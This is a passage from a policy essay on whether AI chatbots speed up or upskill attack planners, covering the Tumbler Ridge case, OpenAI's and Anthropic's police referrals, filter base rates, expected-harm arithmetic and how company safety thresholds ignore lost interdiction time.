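Officials once had similar fears about the internet, which also let people learn and plan without leaving home. Whittaker (2021), in *The online behaviors of Islamic State terrorists in the United States*, examined 231 people and found that they used the internet heavily to contact fellow believers and research what they intended to do. He found little sign that online contact was replacing meetings in person, since most people did both. He also found reason to think that using the internet made them less likely to succeed.

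Jensen and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *The Use of Social Media by United States Extremists*, a START brief on cases from 2005 to 2016. Social media played a growing part in radicalisation over those years, but the extremists who used it did not become more successful at carrying out attacks or travelling abroad to fight. This is probably because people who post about their beliefs are easier to find, and some of the sympathisers they meet online are informants.

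These findings are encouraging, but they don't prove that using the internet led to anyone being caught. Many of Whittaker's subjects wanted to join or support ISIS abroad, so failure often meant an arrest at an airport. People who relied on the internet may also have already been less capable, because someone with trained comrades nearby needs less online advice. And court files contain more about the online lives of people the FBI watched for months than about those of attackers who died.

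Chatbot conversations are also visible to fewer people than social media posts. A threat on Facebook or Telegram can reach hundreds of people, any of whom may report it. Normally only the company can see a chat, so detecting a threat there depends heavily on what the company does. In this respect a chat is more like a search history, which can still expose planners. In 2025, searches about explosives brought the two young men in Belgium to the authorities' attention.

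Whittaker found that online contacts added to offline ones rather than replacing them. If planners use chatbots the same way, they will keep talking to people, and the chat record will be an extra chance to catch them. Nobody has yet shown whether planners use chatbots this way.

### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known case in which a company had to decide what to do with such a record ended in a mass shooting. On 10 February 2026 (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1375*), an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). It was a school shooting and not a terrorist plot in the usual sense, but OpenAI faced the same decision it would face with a terrorist.

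In June 2025 the future attacker spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and management decided against it, The Decoder reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI banned the account but judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold for calling the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

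The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter on 26 February that the attacker had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. She was evidently still using ChatGPT months after the ban, because OpenAI has since told a court how she reacted to updates from the autumn of 2025. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused her requests over 1,800 times and had advised her more than 500 times to seek professional help, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

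OpenAI cites these refusals as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. They also show that a company can refuse to help and still get a warning, since a refused question leaves the same record as an answered one. Hundreds of refusals to one person seem like a strong reason to review the account, although OpenAI has not said how many came before the ban.

A call in June 2025 would have given the police about eight months to prevent the attack, far longer than in most of the cases in which planners used AI. But they might have found nothing to charge her with. She may not have decided on an attack by then, so there may have been no plot to discover. Officers could still have spoken to her and her family and asked about guns. This might have been enough to prevent the attack, or it might have led nowhere, as an early warning did before the Columbine shootings.

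The chat logs would help outsiders judge how clear the warning was. British Columbia's attorney general complained in September that OpenAI had refused to hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). But in December a US federal judge refused to seal the conversations in full and allowed only narrow redactions, so much of the record may soon be public.

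### The trouble with "imminent"

OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 required a threat to be imminent, which conflicted with early warning. A chat record is most useful to the police when it appears long before an attack, but an attack that is months away isn't imminent. A company that applies the threshold strictly will therefore discard the warnings that would give the police the most time.

OpenAI has since relaxed the test. O'Leary wrote that the new criteria allow for the fact that a user may never mention the target, the means and the timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today, so the detection system had worked but the rule for acting on it had failed. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of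 banned users who come back. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), also published in April, describes the company's current procedure. Automated systems scan users' messages and behaviour for signs of violence. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context, including earlier exchanges, and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The risk must still be "imminent", so whether the police are notified depends a lot on how flexibly staff interpret that word.

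According to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), Anthropic also uses human reviewers and has reported users to the police but has published no threshold for doing so. Without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can predict which conversations it would report or check whether it treats similar cases alike.

### What referrals have led to

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company did not say how many concerned planned attacks, how many led to arrests or how the figure compared with earlier quarters. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports of two cases, one in Brazil and one in Florida.

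In the Brazilian case, the authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans with ChatGPT, over two months, to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held the man for 54 days before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could change the meaning of a violent message, for example if the chatbot had just asked for the next chapter of a thriller.

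The Florida report that OpenAI linked to was about cyberstalking. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) describes another Florida case, in which OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had described in detail how he would kill his former girlfriend. He had bought three guns and later pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. This is the most convincing of the known referrals, because he had taken steps outside the chat. But he had also repeatedly called and texted the woman and sent her photographs of the guns, so the chatbot was not the only possible source of a warning.

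Anthropic's referrals vary as much. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in the Florida sheriff's office case, the woman later mentioned getting a new gun, and deputies arrested her at home. After Anthropic told the FBI about a man in South Korea who had threatened the company's headquarters, local police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

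These cases involve threats against relatives, former partners, police officers and an AI company, and none was a terrorist plot with known preparations. Most of the suspects seem to have stated their intentions openly. A filter can more easily catch someone who announces that he will kill a person than someone who asks a series of neutral questions about crowds and chemicals. The referrals therefore show that chat records can lead police to a suspect in time, but they provide little evidence of how often this would work against a careful terrorist.

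The pending case of the Montreal teenager arrested in August could be different. An FBI tip led to his arrest, according to OECD's *Montreal Minor Arrested for Allegedly Using AI to Plan School Attack* (2026), but nobody has said publicly where the FBI got it. If it came from an AI company, this would be the clearest known example of a chatbot conversation exposing an alleged plan for a mass attack. The tip could equally have come from the threats he allegedly posted on Telegram.

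Police also increasingly ask companies for records. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, government requests for the content of conversations rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026, and requests for other data rose from 224 to 620. Most of these requests probably came from officers who already had a suspect, so they helped to build cases and seldom revealed an unknown planner. Emergency requests, which concern urgent threats to life, are closer to prevention. They rose from 10 to 28 over the same period, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the 10 made in 2025.

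### Does a company have to report?

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. British Columbia and the local school board sued the company and Altman in California on 21 September 2026. Victims and their families have also sued. Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that no court has ever held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police. On 7 December OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits.

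The nearest precedent is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it does not have the duty of a therapist whose patient makes "a serious threat against a readily identifiable person". A therapist knows the patient and has a professional relationship with him, whereas a chatbot company has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. Even if courts extended the therapist's duty to chatbot companies, it might not cover many terrorist plots, because someone who wants to attack a crowd may have no identifiable victim in mind.

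The EU's Digital Services Act already imposes a broader duty. It requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The Act doesn't require them to search for such information, and it is unsettled how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot. This kind of duty also gives companies an incentive to look less, because they would then find less that they have to report.

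US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Legislators who want a similar rule for violence would find it harder to define what companies must report. Software can match a known illegal image almost exactly, but the same sentence about a shooting can come from someone planning one, a novelist or a frightened pupil. If companies faced penalties only for failing to report, they would have good reason to report all three.

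### A hundred planners among a billion users

People planning attacks are so rare among chatbot users that they are hard to find even with an excellent filter. Suppose a billion people use chatbots in a year, 100 of them are planning attacks, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 other users. It would find 90 planners but also flag about 100,000 people who are planning nothing, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

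These assumptions favor the filter. They allow only one chance of error per user per year, but a real filter may check every conversation. If each user has 200 conversations a year and the filter wrongly flags one conversation in 10,000, it raises 20 million false alarms a year. A planner's questions can also look so ordinary that the filter would miss far more than one in ten.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. In the table below, the first review keeps 90 per cent of the planners and dismisses 99 per cent of the others. A second, more thorough review keeps 90 per cent of the remaining planners and dismisses 90 per cent of the others who remain.

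| Stage | Planners | Other people | Planners as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the filter | 90 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| After the first review | 81 | 1,000 | 1 in 13 |
| After the second review | 73 | 100 | 2 in 5 |

The labour is affordable. If each first review takes 15 minutes, 100,000 of them take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 full-time employees. Delay could be a bigger problem. The Las Vegas bomber's known questions came only days before the explosion, so a reviewer who reached them after two weeks would have been too late. Companies will have to review flags more quickly if AI does shorten plots.

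The larger harm is to privacy. In this example, strangers read the conversations of 100,000 people who planned nothing, many of whom may have been writing fiction, studying terrorism or describing their own distress. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of leaks, but people still read the conversations. If users learn to expect this, some who are angry or suicidal may stop confiding in a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. Some planners may also become more guarded, so the filter would catch fewer of them.

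The 100 harmless people who remain after the second review get a visit from the police, or worse. According to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution after Tumbler Ridge, telling the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. False leads also take up investigators' time, and in Kaplan's extended queue they occupied nearly all the busy teams.

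Combining a company's flags with what the police already know would reduce the errors further. Suppose the police have earlier reason for concern about half of the planners and one in 1,000 of the other users. If they compared their list with the filter's flags, 45 planners and about 100 other people would appear on both, almost as good a ratio as two rounds of human review achieve. The Washington Examiner reports that Hersman has proposed a similar arrangement, a centre where cleared officials and company representatives would share information about threats. She presents it mainly as a way to understand how terrorist groups use AI. Using it to match individual users would be much more intrusive, because either the company would have to give the police the names of 100,000 mostly innocent people or the police would have to give the company their list of suspects. Matching would also miss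 the other half of the planners, including those with no record, whom the police most need help finding.

A model that runs on a user's own machine gives a company nothing to see.

### Gains and losses together

Company reports could make up for the tips lost when planners confide in chatbots instead of people, but only if companies refer enough of the planners they flag. Suppose the police would stop 80 of 100 plots without chatbots but only 75 with them, because some planners no longer confide in other people. To make up the difference, company reports would have to help the police stop five of the 25 plots that now get through. Assume all 25 planners use a company's chatbot, its filter flags 90 per cent of them, and the police stop half of those they hear about. If the company refers one in ten of the planners it flags, the police stop only about one more plot. If it refers half of them,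 the police stop five or six more, which leaves them slightly better off than before chatbots.

The filter is equally good in both versions, and only the decision to refer differs. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 and now says it would decide the other way. It has not published how many accounts its systems flag, so we can't use its count of referrals to calculate how often it refers flagged accounts. Its first regular safety report is due in early 2027, but according to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

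## What each effect implies for weighing misuse

An AI company has to decide which questions its chatbot should answer, and a government has to decide how much to spend on the risk that terrorists will use AI. Both decisions depend on how much harm AI adds and how it adds it. The speed effect and the skill effect contribute to different parts of that harm, so a safeguard against one may do little about the other.

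### Four factors

Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. Kempkey and colleagues assess it for terrorism by multiplying the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity. In their formula, a plot that police stop and a plot that fails through ignorance both lower the success rate, so the formula can't separate speed from skill. Splitting the success rate in two solves this:

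expected harm = attempts × share able to carry them out × share not interdicted × average severity

A planner counts as able if his attack would succeed when nobody stopped him. Severity is the harm that an average completed attack does.

The speed effect raises the share of plots that go unstopped, unless nobody could have noticed the plot during the time saved. The skill effect raises the share of planners who are capable and may make attacks more severe, but longer preparation can lower the share of plots that go unstopped. If AI draws more people into plotting, the number of attempts rises. A change in the evidence that plots leave behind can raise or lower the share that go unstopped.

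In the earlier example of 100 attempts a year, half of the planners are able to carry out an attack and one in five of those goes undetected, so ten attacks occur. Halving the whole preparation time raises the number of attacks to about 17. If AI instead makes three-quarters of the planners able, but their plots take about 40 per cent longer, the undetected share falls to 15 per cent and about 11 attacks occur.

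| What AI does | Able planners | Undetected (per cent) | Attacks | Able planners stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Halves the whole preparation time | 50 | 33 | 17 | 33 |
| Saves only time when nobody could have noticed | 50 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Adds skill, plots 40 per cent longer | 75 | 15 | 11 | 64 |
| Adds skill, plots no longer | 75 | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| Adds skill, plots twice as long | 75 | 11 | 8 | 67 |
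| Adds skill and halves preparation time | 75 | 33 | 25 | 50 |

Added speed leads to 17 attacks and added skill to 11, so the skill effect does more harm only if it raises average severity by about half. If the whole rise comes from the 25 newly able planners, their attacks have to be about 2.4 times as harmful as the others. That is plausible if a chatbot helps someone move from a knife to a working bomb, but not if it only helps them avoid a mistake in a simple attack.

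The comparison depends on the assumptions. If added skill doubles the length of plots, AI does net harm only if severity rises by more than a fifth.

The effects also multiply. Speed alone adds about seven attacks, and skill alone adds five if plots don't get longer, but together they add 15. Good evidence for one effect is therefore a reason to worry more about the other.

The last column shows why official statistics on foiled plots can mislead. Police stop fewer able planners when plots get faster, but they stop more when planners get more skilful. A record number of foiled plots could therefore accompany either a rise or a fall in attacks.

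The factors are not independent, either. If AI draws in 50 more people but only one in ten of them is able, the number of able planners rises from 50 to 55 and the number of attacks from 10 to 11. Assuming that the newcomers were as able as the rest would give an estimate of 15 attacks.

### Help with public information

When a company learns that an attacker used its chatbot, it often replies that the information was already public, as OpenAI did after the Las Vegas explosion. This implies that the chatbot provided no uplift. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its chatbot to behave, contains a version of this argument, listing the free availability of information as a reason to give a possible harm less weight.

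The argument addresses the worry about skill only if this particular planner would have found and understood the information. Many people would not have, judging by the novices who had only a search engine in the Scale AI and SecureBio trial.

The argument that the planner would have found the answer anyway is even weaker against the worry about speed. He would have found it later, and the delay might have given police the time they needed. Searching can also expose him, as it exposed the two young men in Belgium. Suppose that, in the version of the model that counts steps, a chatbot replaces one of the ten risky steps, asking strangers on a forum. The share of plots that go undetected then rises from about 20 to about 23 per cent, and ten attacks become nearly 12. Replacing a search that nobody could have seen would not raise that share.

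The argument is at its strongest where searching was never the slow part, for example because the planner was waiting for a delivery anyway.

Help with public information is therefore harmless only if the planner would have found the information anyway, no other step in the plot was waiting for it, and looking for it would not have led to his detection. A company can judge the first condition fairly well by trying a search engine, but it usually can't judge the other two from a conversation.

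What counts as freely available also changes as chatbots spread. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, takes into account what other companies' models can do. The company reasons that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. This is true of a single company's decision, but if every company reasons this way, each can excuse its own model by pointing to the others. Google DeepMind partly acknowledges this problem, saying that its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopt similar ones. For weapons capabilities, it avoids the problem by using a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI.

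Anthropic doesn't treat public availability as decisive. It thinks Claude should probably tell people which household chemicals are dangerous to combine, because the answer is easy to find and useful for safety. It wants Claude to be more hesitant to give detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas, even if they are available elsewhere, because giving them readily would be out of character for Claude. That reason would apply even if the answer had no effect on any plot.

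### Rare and severe attacks

The attacks that matter most may barely change an average. Suppose the ten attacks a year in the example kill two people each. The speed effect raises the number of attacks to about 17 and the annual toll from 20 deaths to about 33. Now suppose AI leaves those attacks unchanged but creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that somebody succeeds with a weapon that kills 50,000 people. That adds 50 expected deaths a year, nearly four times as many as the speed effect adds.

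Such a risk comes mainly from the skill effect. Very few people could carry out an attack on that scale today, so helping them work faster adds little risk, but helping many others acquire the ability could create a risk that hardly existed before. So someone who believes in the skill effect will worry most about biological weapons, even though terrorists hardly ever use them, while someone who believes in the speed effect will worry about guns, vehicles and simple bombs.

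The conclusion depends on the yearly chance of the severe attack. If that chance is 1 in 3,750, the attack adds only as much expected harm as the speed effect. If it is 1 in 100,000, the attack adds half an expected death a year. At any of these probabilities, nearly every year would pass without such an attack, so attack records don't show which one is right. The laboratory trial in Boston, which found no sign of a large effect on novices, is a reason to estimate a low chance, but only for the models of mid-2025.

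Companies have built their safety policies around severe attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Faster preparation for a familiar kind of attack would hardly count as novel, so OpenAI's criteria probably exclude most of the speed effect.

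### Ordinary requests

Most of the help that would save time for someone planning an attack is everyday help, such as directions, opening hours, price comparisons or translations. Nearly everyone who asks for these things is innocent.

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot when a market is busiest, and one of them is planning an attack. If the chatbot refuses, each spends ten minutes finding out some other way. The refusals use up about 19 years of people's time in total and delay the planner by ten minutes. Even if police could notice him at any point in his last five weeks and had an 80 per cent chance of catching him in that time, ten more minutes would give them only about a one in 3,000 chance of catching him.

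Now suppose the question is about a weapon that could kill 10,000 people. One asker in a million is again malicious, and a good answer raises his chance of success by 1 in 1,000. Answering everyone then causes ten expected deaths. Refusing everyone loses the same 19 years as before, far less than the years of life that ten people would lose. In practice the loss from refusing would be even smaller, because few people need such an answer and a company can make exceptions for verified researchers.

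Anthropic recommends much the same reasoning. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them, since its choices work more like policies than individual decisions. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one asker in a million could use them to do harm. Others are fine even if most askers intend harm, because they could do little damage or the benefit to everyone else is high. Anthropic also warns against treating an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, since a refusal can deprive people of information or support they need.

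Refusal is therefore a reasonable defence against the skill effect in a few narrow subjects, but a poor one against the speed effect, because a company would have to deny everyone the conveniences it wanted to deny planners. The main exception is a user who reveals his intent. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who says he wants to kill his sister with it. Refusing him has almost no effect on other users, and his message gives the company something to report. Reporting works against both effects, though false alarms limit its usefulness.

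Anthropic also says Claude need not act as if it were the last line of defence, because other safeguards exist. The four factors support this for the skill effect. If police stop four out of five able planners, an answer that makes one more planner able leads to an average of 0.2 attacks. The argument is weaker for the speed effect, because an answer that cuts a planner's exposed time weakens one of those safeguards by leaving police less time to act.

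### What company thresholds count

Several AI companies publish capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Their thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are almost entirely about skill.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, among other areas. According to the text quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level in this area if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's help is compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The definition does not take into account how long the novice would have taken with those tools.

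Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two relevant thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so specialists in the field. The baseline for this second threshold is a world with only the best AI of 2023.

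Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to the expected-harm formula. A model reaches it if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Expected harm could in principle include attacks that succeed because police had less time, but the company does not list police time among the factors it suggests for judging the remaining risk. Those factors include how well the safeguards work, how widely the company releases the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar misuse has happened before.

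The companies do consider speed when they assess other risks. OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks covers models that remove the bottlenecks to scaling up such attacks, and OpenAI has since reported that it could not rule out the higher Critical level. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of research is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. Google DeepMind considers the time available to respond when it discusses manipulation, and argues that costly security measures are less necessary there because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The same reasoning would make a violent plot more worrying if AI left less time to respond to it, but the company does not apply it to weapons.

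These thresholds also leave out most of the plots that police deal with, because stabbings and vehicle attacks fall far below the scale of harm the thresholds cover. Anthropic notes that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and that its rules for users deal with other concerns. How misuse is weighed for an ordinary attack therefore depends more on those rules and on the constitution.

The constitution lists eight factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves, including how likely it is, whether Claude's help makes a difference, how severe and reversible it would be, how many people it would affect, whether Claude causes it directly, and how vulnerable the people involved are. The loss of time to stop a plot isn't on the list. It could count as part of the likelihood of harm, but a chatbot that considers only whether a planner could succeed would miss it.

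### Profiling attackers by time

Zhang has proposed making time an explicit part of risk assessment. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, surveyed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that many describe the people they fear only vaguely, with labels such as "terrorists" or "low-skilled". The paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, recommends that companies describe each imagined attacker by six attributes before they test a model. These are skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. The time horizon is how long the attacker pursues his aim, including preparation, and it has five tiers:

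- under 24 hours
- a day to a week
- a week to a month
- one to six months
- over six months

Zhang drew the tiers partly from the American Terrorism Study and partly from Mandiant's figures on how long intruders stay inside computer networks, and acknowledges that the two sources measure different phases of an attack. Zhang gives the middle half of the terrorist planning cycles as 20 to about 95 days, but the paper's own quartiles put it at about 20 to 285 days, so the typical range is much wider than stated.

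In this scheme, a longer horizon counts as greater capability. That makes sense when the horizon measures patience, because someone prepared to spend six months can learn more and recover from more mistakes than someone who gives up after a week. But if it measures the time he needs, and AI lets him finish the same plot in three weeks instead of five months, he drops from the fourth tier to the third and appears less capable, even though police have less time to find him.

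Zhang added the two shortest tiers because AI may shorten preparation, so the proposal accounts for faster plots. But it doesn't account for how shorter preparation affects the attacker's chance of being caught. Adding a second entry for how long others could notice the attacker would correct this.

The tiers could still help measure a speed effect. Researchers could give one group a week to finish a harmless but comparable task with AI, and another group three months to finish the same task without it. If the groups did equally well, AI would have moved the task down two tiers. Zhang's advice to allow for the time participants need to get used to the test would matter a great deal for the group with only a week.

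| Document | What counts | Compared with | Lost interdiction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Novices able to create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 | Not in the High threshold |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Help with making chemical or biological weapons | Best AI of 2023, for novel weapons | Not in the thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | Not named, but could count as expected harm |
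| Anthropic's constitution | Likelihood, severity, breadth and other factors | Freely available information | Not named, but could count as likelihood |
| Zhang's proposal | The attacker's skills, resources and time | No set comparison | Not counted, and more time ranks as more capable |

So none of the five explicitly counts lost interdiction time. One reason may be that companies can test what a model enables people to do but have no figures on when police discover plots. Murray and colleagues criticize thresholds more broadly, arguing that because companies measure capability instead of risk, they cannot tell how much their safeguards reduce the risk or whether they have done enough. To include interdiction time, companies would need police and intelligence agencies to estimate how often they discover plots at each stage.

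### Would the effort do more good elsewhere?

Some terrorism researchers think AI already gets too much attention. Agencies have limited money and staff, and an analyst who studies imaginary AI plots has less time for real tips. These researchers also point out that in the 2000s, political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and then of devastating cyberattacks, while many actual attackers turned to knives and vehicles.

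The numbers in the example support this objection on speed. If planners use AI in one plot in 20, roughly the share of known cases, and it halves their preparation time, eliminating that advantage would prevent one attack every three years. Better handling of tips that raised the share of able planners stopped from 80 to 85 per cent would prevent about two and a half attacks every year, because it would work against all plots. Planners would have to use AI in about 45 per cent of plots before the two measures prevented the same number of attacks. The comparison ignores what each measure costs, and the true share of plots involving AI is probably higher than the known share. But the gap is wide enough that better police work looks like the safer choice against ordinary attacks.

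The objection applies less to safeguards that AI companies pay for, since that money would not otherwise go to the police. Users bear most of the burden of those safeguards, through refusals and lost privacy.

Those who want more attention on AI reply that the record of past attacks is a bad guide to rare disasters. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) describe the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based only on the first group leaves out the other two, which may contain the worst harms.

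Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack with radioactive material in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues don't conclude that every frightening scenario deserves funding. They expect the method to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because an alarming scenario may receive a very low probability once an underwriter has to price it.

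This reply is convincing for the skill effect, where a single success could outweigh decades of ordinary attacks. It is much weaker for the claim that AI shortens ordinary plots. Stabbings, shootings and simple bombings are common enough for researchers to study, so rarity can't explain the lack of evidence that AI speeds them up. A government could accept the argument from severity and still spend little on the speed effect. It could instead pay for work to counter biological weapons and for investigators to follow up tips sooner, which would help whether or not the planner had used a chatbot.
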